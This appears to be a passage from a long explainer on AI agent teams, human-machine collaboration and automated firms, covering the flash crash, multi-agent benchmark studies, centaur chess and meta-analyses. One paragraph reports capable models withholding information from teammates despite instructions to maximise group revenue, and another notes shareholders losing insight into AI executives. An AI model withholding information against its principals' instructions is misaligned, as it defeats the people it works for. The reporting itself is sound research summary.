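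According to US regulators' September 2010 report on the flash crash of May 6, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. that day to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a stock index. The program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders' programs bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them back and forth to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, most of it within minutes, and some shares sold for a penny.

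At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices soon recovered. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A person could not have diagnosed the problem and intervened within those 14 seconds, so people had to decide in advance when trading should stop. Each trading firm's programs could stop only that firm's trading. Many did so to protect their owners, which left even fewer buyers. Halting everyone requires an authority over all the traders, and someone has to judge which price movements are harmful. Within weeks, US regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual large stocks whose prices moved 10% in five minutes. The pauses slow the network to give people and slower programs time to respond.

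### The fully automated firm

Patel makes the fullest case for a company staffed and managed entirely by AI, in an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes that companies already have AGI. At Google, his example, chief executive Sundar Pichai can't directly oversee 200,000 employees and learns about most of their work from filtered reports. An AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies would review every software change and answer every customer according to one plan, and the central AI would absorb what they learned.

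Such a company could also use computing power wherever it was most valuable. Patel thinks it could be reasonable to spend $100 billion a year on the chief executive's thinking. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he also argues that successful companies don't take over the economy today because they can't copy their people and culture. An AI company could copy both, so the best companies would multiply and improve much faster than human ones do.

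Patel was 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He expected employees' private aims to stop being a problem, but he expected the conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI executives. He also thought the firm would still need profits and losses to show whether its plans were working.

The best reply to Patel is that he compares an all-AI company with a company of people, while a company with the same AI executives and copies, plus a few people, would have nearly all the same advantages. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes companies like this, with human boards of directors and some human workers but effectively no human managers. In that history, the first companies without human workers are mostly gimmicks. Patel doesn't estimate how often those few people would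 delay decisions or make them worse.

People may also know things that the copies don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is spread among many people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens this objection, because it can record local knowledge that nobody had put into words and process far more of it than a human manager could. An essay quoted on the Cosmos Institute's blog is more doubtful. It argues that AI can learn to drive, but that markets depend on a dense web of human intentions. A reader replied that predictions about what AI will fail at have often been wrong over the past decade.

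Even if the reader is right, Patel's point about profits and losses still applies to the all-AI company. However well its executives judge people, it has to put a new product on sale and wait to see whether customers buy it. By Amdahl's law, that wait would take up a growing share of the company's time as everything else got faster, and removing the staff would not shorten it.

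## When does a team of machines do better than one machine?

A team of machines tends to do better than one machine on work that splits into separate parts, or on work where an automatic check can pick the best of many attempts. On much other work, a team does no better or does worse, and it usually costs more.

Most of the advantages of leaving people out don't require a network, so a machine-only network needs some other advantage over a single agent. A single agent also works at night and writes faster than people can read. It could search for the blood-pressure trials, extract the numbers and check its own draft. Dividing the job among several agents adds messages, and each message can leave something out.

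### One task under five arrangements

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, across six benchmarks and model families from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, and most teams had three working agents. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

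*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the study's preprint, uses the example of researching a company merger. An agent doing this research might misread a revenue figure in thousands as one in millions.

- A single agent searches the news, reads the company's official filings and writes the answer, keeping everything in one memory. It loses nothing in handoffs, but no other agent checks its work. Unless it notices the wrong figure itself, its later steps build on it.
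- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The wrong figure goes straight into the answer, even if another agent found the right one.
- With an orchestrator, one worker covers the news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations. The orchestrator combines their reports and can notice that two figures clash. But it sees only what the workers chose to write, and a mistake in its own instructions can mislead all of them.
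- Agents that talk to each other exchange findings over three rounds of debate and then agree on an answer. Any of them can challenge the figure, but they can also adopt it.
- The combination has an orchestrator and also lets workers exchange some messages directly. This gives the team two chances to catch the error and more messages to misunderstand. Failures of coordination, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the orchestrator alone and 3.2% for debate.

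The table gives the average number of turns (steps of reasoning and response) and the average scores on two benchmarks. One consists of financial questions like the merger example. In the other, PlanCraft, agents try to make objects in the game Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Financial analysis | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | about 55% | 17.0% |
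| Agents that debate | 26.1 | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Orchestrator with workers | 27.7 | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Combination | 44.3 | 60.4% | 34.6% |

On the financial questions, the orchestrator's team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, a gain of 28 percentage points. News, filings and operations are separate subjects, so three agents could study them in more depth than one agent working through them in turn.

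On PlanCraft, every team did worse than the single agent, and independent agents scored 70.0% lower. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. In a team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary. The computing budget was fixed, so messages about the other two jobs left less of it for planning.

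Results on the other benchmarks were closer. Debate raised scores from 31.8% to 34.7% on web research and from 62.9% to 66.4% on office tasks. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent at fixing software, by 2.1% to 14.9%. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than whether a team did it.

### What "error amplification" measures

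Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the combination and 4.4 for the orchestrator. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. If a single agent already fails half the time, independent agents cannot give 17 times as many wrong answers, though a reader could interpret the figure that way.

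The latest version defines the figure as the extra work that coordination failures cause. The researchers estimated it from the agents' records. The paper also gives a ratio for failed tasks, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails 50 of 100 tasks, a ratio of 1.2 means the team fails 60.

Error amplification alone didn't predict how well a team would do once the analysis controlled for other factors. It did more damage where a single agent was already accurate. The figures therefore support comparing the agents' outputs, but they don't show that an orchestrator makes a team four times as reliable.

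### Why better models gain less from teammates

The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others was unlikely to improve the result. Kim and colleagues applied this rule to software fixes and command-line tasks, and it was right in 15 of 16 cases. But each of those tests used only 20 tasks, so a single score could be off by about 20 percentage points. The office tasks were an exception, where debate helped even though a single agent already scored 62.9%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

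The benefit might shrink for the same reason that a human reviewer can lower a good machine's accuracy. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to agents that may change their answers after each round of discussion. If 30% of wrong agents switch to the right answer and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong one, discussion lowers accuracy whenever more than 75% of the agents start out right. This assumes that the rates stay fixed, but better agents may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

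Tests of three newer models on web research fit this pattern. Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 45%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. The best team for each scored between 48% and 50%, so teamwork added three points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each of the other two. Teams can still be useful as models get stronger, because people can give those models harder tasks on which a single agent again fails most of the time.

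Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict scores from the model's ability, the number of tools and the way the agents coordinate. It explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, or 41% with a measure of ability based on agents' own tasks. It was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. The arrangement it ranked first was the best one in 87% of the cases not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random guessing. But for the three newer models, it always ranked the combination first, which was never the best.

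### More agents or more computing?

Five agents make at least five attempts at a question, so comparing them with one agent that answers once doesn't show whether working together helped. A single model can also answer five times and take its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team did no better than repeated attempts without discussion.

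One of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than a single attempt. A vote on the same five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the group less accurate.

Messages can add information only if the agents know different things. When all the agents have the same documents, discussion is just one way to apply more computing to them, and a single agent could do the same by thinking longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with teams on questions that take several steps to answer. Given the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well as the teams or better. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when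 teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the tests covered four models and five kinds of team, and the researchers attributed the result to information that agents lose when they pass on intermediate results.

A team of agents can do better than a single agent even when both have the same budget. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team with an orchestrator. The team did better on three of four tasks.

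Agents with different information must also share it for the team to benefit. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Groups using OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved the results, so developers may be able to fix this problem through training or design.

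### How errors compound over a long task

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, but over 1,000 steps it falls back to about 37%.

This calculation assumes that nothing catches a mistake before the next step builds on it. If a check catches nine mistakes out of ten and the agent redoes those steps, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The agent then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, although it is no better at performing each step.

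How much a check helps depends on what it can detect. A software test runs a program and compares the output with the correct one, so it misses errors in situations that nobody wrote a test for. A proof checker is a program that rejects any invalid step in a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the mathematician meant to prove. For work without an automatic test, such as a summary of drug trials, a second agent can review the first one's work. This helps much less if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors).

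Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to check each move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate agent handled each move, and several copies of the model voted on the move until one answer was three votes ahead.

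If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

When *p* is 99% and *k* is 3, the wrong answer wins only about once in a million moves. Each move takes about three votes, and a 100-move task is almost certain to succeed. A million-move task still has only about a one-in-three chance of being completed without an error, but raising the required lead to four votes increases that to 99%. The number of votes needed per move therefore grows much more slowly than the length of the task.

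The system used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning that made several votes wrong at once. In a test on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never both made a mistake on the same position.

The puzzle was unusually well suited to this method because each move has one right answer, and the instructions gave every agent the strategy and the current position of the disks. A short conventional program could also have solved it. The experiment shows that many unreliable steps can together produce a reliable result, but the agents didn't have to work out how to divide the task, which is often the hard part of professional work.

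### Teams of up to 100 agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams with newer models. The researchers gave 100 agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including writing formal proofs, speeding up code for graphics chips and finding ways to exploit a web browser. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked either alone or in ten teams of ten. Team members had no manager or fixed roles, but they could read and post notes in a shared forum. An automatic scorer rated every attempt, and only the best one counted.

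The best of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 lone agents on ten of the 12 tasks. Its score was 27% higher on average. The largest gain came on a task that required writing a difficult theorem's proof in formal language, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also put all 100 agents into one team. The ten small teams beat the large team on every task, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Its score also fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 agents to 100.

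Their explanation is that teamwork raises the average score, while repeated attempts increase the chance of an unusually good one. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts will on average score about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

The formula is only rough for small *N*, but exact values are easy to calculate. In a task about classifying points in a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 lone agents should score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the best of ten such teams should score about 1.5 standard deviations above that, or 92.1. The best team should therefore beat the best lone agent, even though the teams make only a tenth as many attempts. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit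 from choosing the best of several.

Bell curves describe some of these tasks poorly, and the model correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12. The method also depends on the scorer. If the doctor received ten different reports on the blood-pressure drug, she would need a way to tell which was best.

A team of ten agents using the small model cost about as much as one or two agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Wang and colleagues compared these teams with five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same total cost, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. In the proof task, eight teams reached 52.0, while the five stronger agents reached 47.9. But the comparison may favor the teams, because Wang and colleagues priced the small model by the cost of running the chips and the stronger one by what its developer charges.

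A manager made these teams worse, even though the orchestrator succeeded on financial questions. Each worker had a clear subject to cover on those questions, but in an open-ended search for a better solution, no one knows in advance how to divide the work.

How agents share information also affects how large a team can usefully become. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula implies that eight agents take about 15 times as many turns as one. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which eight agents took only 5.4 times as many turns as one on web research. In the older systems it was compared with, every agent had to read the whole group's output, so each added agent meant more reading for all the others. With about 20 million tokens per question, eight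 ScaleMAS agents answered 60% of questions correctly, while 16 agents in one of the older systems answered 26% correctly. On fixing software, though, ScaleMAS stopped improving after eight agents.

Results are less favorable to teams that have to build one large product together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to write whole programs. A main agent could hand parts of the job to as many as 20 others at once. On randomly chosen programs, allowing this raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about one to five percentage points, and it cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

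The team gained more on hard programs, and Lyu and colleagues investigated why. One task was to rebuild a database tool, using a working copy for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its own checks succeeded, although its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. With helpers, it reached 77%. But a single agent told to try every function of the working copy first reached 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and helpers added only two points. Much of the team's advantage had come from more thorough checking, which the newer model did without help.

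Helpers also start with an empty memory. In runs of up to 20 hours, a single agent with a long conversation history kept making small edits to the same code, with little improvement. When Lyu and colleagues instead passed the code through a series of sessions that each began with an empty conversation, early progress was faster on all three programs tested. The full team still overtook the single agent late in these runs at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. The team's code was also better organized, with more files and shorter functions. But each long team run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent treated the work as finished.

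Parallel agents must also each discover a project's conventions, *SquidAgent* (2026) points out, while a single agent works them out once and remembers them. Whether a team is worth the extra expense can depend on the software that runs the agents. *SoL-Pi* (2026) reports a two-hour test in which agents tried to speed up a program. A single agent cut the running time to 1,333 machine cycles for $39.20. An ordinary team reached only 1,366 for $82.12, while a team with more efficient software reached 1,127 for $60.11.

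### Debates inside one model

Some of what a team does may already happen inside one machine. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that this writing often resembles a conversation between people who disagree. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with related models that lacked this training on 8,262 problems, using another AI model to label the passages.

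After adjusting for length, the share of texts containing both questions and answers to them was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for the related DeepSeek-V3. The share with shifts of perspective was 21 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its solution to a chemistry problem with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without rechecking any step and got it wrong.

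This conversational style seems to contribute to the better answers. When the researchers rewarded small models only for accuracy and correct formatting, the models began to question themselves and change perspective. Models that had first practiced on dialogues improved faster than those that had practiced on monologues, especially early in training. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, strengthening an internal feature linked to surprise in conversation also raised accuracy. It is harder to establish that the text really contains several "perspectives", because that depends on another model's interpretation of it.

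Kim, Gu and colleagues would count such a model as a single agent, because one model makes all the decisions in one continuous process. Their single agents may therefore have already held a kind of debate internally, which could be another reason why teams added little for capable models. The voices inside one model are also not a group by the test of cutting the cables between computers, because none of them could keep working without the others. They share one memory, so they lose nothing in handoffs, but if that memory lacks some information, none of them have it. Separate agents can read different documents at the same time, which a model working through a single stream of text can't do.

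## What happened to human-computer teams in chess and Go?

Until the 1990s, the best chess players were people. Machines then overtook them, but for roughly another decade a person working with a machine seemed to play better than either alone. Today, a person can add almost nothing to a machine's play. Go went through the same stages much faster. The evidence that human-machine teams were once the best players is weaker than the idea's fame suggests.

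### Kasparov's experiment and the freestyle tournaments

In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that matches between people and machines held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong".

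In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, another leading player, played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer running a chess engine, a program that searches for good moves. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had canceled his advantage in calculation. Since both sides were human-computer teams, the match couldn't show whether either team was better than a computer alone.

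The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008, did allow that comparison. Any combination of people and engines could enter, including an engine alone. A human and an engine playing as a team became known as a centaur.

Human-computer teams dominated the first event. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Neither of the two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, reached the quarter-finals. The only quarter-finalist running without human help lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

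Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they competed against. Under the Elo rating system, a player without a computer is expected to score about 0.3% of the available points against an opponent rated 1,000 points higher. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at guiding their engines. He described the result as "weak human + machine + better process" beating both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

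One tournament is limited support for such a general claim. The amateurs won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. They had also won the two earlier stages by a full point each, so the result was probably not all luck. But two years later, the same team finished 54th of 112 in the main tournament of the sixth event. Rivals may have learned the method, or better engines may have made it less useful. Cramton later reached the final of the eighth event, though, under another name.

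### Engines playing alone catch up

The second event, in 2006, gave each side only 45 minutes plus five seconds per move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that a team driven by Hydra won. Vasik Rajlich, a strong player who had written the engine Rybka, came second with Rybka's help, and Rybka playing alone came third. The organizers then planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, to let people "play a more constructive role".

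By 2007, even the longer limit didn't give most people a clear advantage. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the participants in the sixth event's main tournament let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten who qualified for the final were engines alone, so engines alone qualified about as often as everyone else. Mission Control, an engine running on 32 processors, took first place.

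But Rajlich won the final together with his wife Iweta, also a strong player, and Mission Control came sixth. No engine playing alone had won any of the first six events. Apparently, the best centaurs were still ahead of the best engines, but the typical centaur no longer was. This is uncertain, because the entrants used very different computers and each final had only a few games.

### What Regan's data show

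Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves instead of the results. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, which he wrote with Haworth, had introduced a way to estimate playing strength from the quality of each move, as judged by a strong engine searching deeply. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used a similar approach to compare 850 performances from the freestyle events with 849 by computers alone from the same period. Each performance included at least 100 moves.

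The judge was Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, and Regan used three measures:

- Move matching is the share of moves that are the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- Average error is how much worse the chosen moves are than Stockfish's choice, according to Stockfish's own evaluation.
- Scaled error adjusts the average for the state of the game, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

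The two groups were almost the same size, so if they played equally well, each should supply about half of the top performances. On move matching, freestyle supplied eight of the top ten, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, it supplied slightly less than half.

These results can both be true because a move that differs from Stockfish's first choice may be almost as good, or it may lose the game. Suppose one player matches Stockfish's first choice on 65 of 100 moves and loses a fifth of a pawn on each of the others. Another matches it on 55 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the rest. The first player's total error is 7 pawns and the second's is 4.5, so the second player is more accurate despite matching Stockfish less often.

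Centaurs may have matched Stockfish more often because they compared several engines and chose moves the engines agreed on. That would raise their matching score even when another move was just as good. If error is the better measure of quality, Regan's data don't show that centaurs played better than computers alone.

The data don't show that they played worse, either. The most accurate computer games came from matches that gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, longer than the freestyle players had. The judge was also imperfect, because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan and Haworth's method ideally uses a judge far stronger than the players, which is easier to find for people than for centaurs and engines.

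An earlier version of Regan's study had helped make the case for centaurs. It used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves, but many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Regan switched to Stockfish because that overlap could have biased the results.

### Choosing between engines

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed freestyle chess at length in his book *Average Is Over*. *What are humans still good for?*, a 2013 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, lists four ways in which people could improve on an engine. They could steer its search toward promising moves, decide when it should stop thinking, prepare traps in the opening, and notice where engines disagreed and have them analyze those positions further. Cowen expected the last of these to remain useful the longest.

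The 2005 winners worked in much this way, as they explained in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer possible moves, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. The teammates explored different lines and compared the engines' evaluations of the promising ones. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions. In the decisive game of the final, they rejected a pawn move that almost every engine ranked first. They moved their queen instead, because they thought the opponent would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his center pawns.

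The method also depended on chess knowledge. Stephen had tested that game's opening in hundreds of games between engines, and one of its key moves came from a correspondence game he had found months before. Kasparov's "better process" therefore included extensive preparation as well as skill at running software.

Choosing between engines became harder as they improved. When one engine played endgames well and another played blocked positions badly, a person could learn which to trust. Better engines had fewer obvious weaknesses, so a person needed more time to search deeply enough to find a serious disagreement between them. Cowen cited players on a computer chess forum who suspected that people no longer helped in 90-minute games, though they still did with a day for each move. He predicted that the human contribution would fall to zero or below. Cotra calls a contribution below zero "supremacy".

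A program can also do the choosing. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) built a team of ten players from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that had learned chess by playing against itself. All ten players shared one neural network, and a label determined which one it played as. Nine were rewarded for winning and for reaching positions unlike those of their teammates, while the tenth was rewarded only for winning.

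The researchers matched the team against the ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, with about a tenth of a second per move. The tenth player, the strongest overall, scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. But different players were best in different openings. When a program chose a player for each opening, based on how the players had done in other games from the same position, the team scored 57.18%, a lead of about 50 points. Perfect choices would have produced 58.6%, so the program achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain.

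This was simpler than the freestyle players' job, because the program made one choice per opening and kept to it. On chess puzzles, it chose for each position separately. All ten players searched for a move, and a rule picked one player's move based on the players' own estimates of how good their moves were. In the largest version of the test, this solved 9.16% more of one set of 200 difficult puzzles than the strongest player did alone. On three of the other four sets, the difference was less than 1%. The players often found solutions that the rule failed to pick, and switching between players during a single search didn't work well.

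In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, Cowen took these results to mean that a program now does the centaur's old job. The experiment shows that a program can do some of that job without help, but it doesn't show whether a person would have chosen better, because no people made the choices in it.

People can still solve some chess positions that engines get wrong. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 of these, including some by the physicist Roger Penrose, and a smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of them. After it trained by playing games from those positions, without being given the solutions, it solved 96%. The machine could mostly correct the weakness by training once someone had identified it. It did much worse when it had to apply what it learned from one unusual position to a very different one.

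### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

In correspondence chess, players may use engines freely and, unlike freestyle players, can think about a move for days. In the final of the 33rd world championship, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), the other ten were wins only because one player, a former world champion, had died. The ten opponents awarded those wins shared the title.

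The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players. In August 2026, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" ChessBase reported a draw rate of 55% in the main tournament of the last freestyle event in 2008, up from about 50% in earlier events with the same time limit.

Stronger players draw more often because they make fewer mistakes that an opponent can exploit. As The Spectator explains, the organizers of a leading engine championship start games from unbalanced positions to avoid constant draws. The draws in correspondence chess suggest that differences between the human players no longer affect the results. A player who contributed more than an opponent should win at least occasionally.

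But every player in these finals can use an engine, so the draws don't show how an engine would do without a human. If it also drew every game, adding a person would increase the cost without gaining any points, as in Cotra's chess example.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Both versions had first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced that October, began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

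After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days, it beat Master by 89 games to 11. The second result is the better test of whether human games were needed, because Master shared most of AlphaGo Zero's design. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

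Here, people were absent from both the training data and the games. Since neither program had a human partner, the matches don't show whether a professional could have improved Master's play. A program that wins almost every game can still have weaknesses. Zahavy and colleagues cite research in which opponents designed to exploit such weaknesses beat very strong Go programs.

### Does the history apply to other work?

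*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) collects comments in which Gwern Branwen argued that humans no longer had a role in chess and Go, as he thought everyone should have expected. He estimated that the era of centaurs, or human-computer teams, lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. He thought it would have been shorter in chess if researchers hadn't lost interest after Deep Blue. As engines kept improving, he argued, the human partner was bound to become a liability. The post's title contains a broader prediction that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years.

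One commenter replied that nobody can generalize so easily from "bounded-options full-information games" to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had generalized from the same games when the lesson was more comforting. This is a fair criticism of using centaurs to predict the future of work, but it doesn't answer the objection to Gwern's own pessimistic prediction, which also relies on chess being a good guide to other work.

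Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the result of each game is certain and easy to obtain. Kasparov thought full information made chess "directly susceptible to computing power", unlike poker, where players hide their cards. But machines became better than people at poker too, so hidden information alone doesn't guarantee humans a role.

The ease of testing probably matters more. It let AlphaGo Zero learn from millions of its own games without a teacher, and it let Zahavy and colleagues' program use the results of hundreds of earlier games to choose a player for each opening. In both cases, test results replaced human judgement about which moves or players were better.

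| Work | Fixed rules | Full information | Cheap, certain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Finding faster algorithms | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Poker | Yes | No | Yes, over many hands |
| Fixing software | Partly | Partly | Only for what the tests cover |
| Developing a drug | No | No | No, trials take years |
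| Running a company | No | No | No, profits are slow and have many causes |

The work nearest the top of the table is the most likely to develop as chess did. Researchers have already extended AlphaZero's methods to find better ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. But a person may still choose which problem is worth solving, a choice chess players never have to make.

Machines may also overtake people in other work, but it would be harder to tell when they had. Chess players could compare human-computer teams with engines over thousands of games. A hospital that has an expert review its machines' reports on drug trials has no comparable test. It could take years to find out that it had kept a reviewer who made the reports worse, or dismissed one who made them better.

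## Does adding a person to a capable machine improve the result?

In experiments, adding a person to a machine has, on average, made the result worse when the machine was better at the task than the person, and improved it when the machine was weaker. In most of these experiments, people had to decide when to trust a machine's advice. People contributed more in some studies where they had a separate part of the task or could converse with the machine.

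### The average over 420 papers

The largest collection of these experiments is the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 cases with a result for the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of how much individual scores vary:

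*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two average scores, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimates of the difference when groups are small; with 20 people in each group, it is 0.98. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.53 means a gain of about 5 points, and −0.35 means a loss of about 3.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

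This scale makes it possible to average results for accuracy, speed and quality, but it can make a small gain look large when participants' scores are very similar. A two-point gain has a *g* of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 1.0 if the standard deviation is two points.

The 171 effects come from 54 experiments, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. But *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found a loss in an almost entirely different set of studies, most of which used older kinds of AI. It analyzed 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

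AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. A model from another company then checked 30 papers at each stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers it checked. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check and warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

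### Compared with the machine alone

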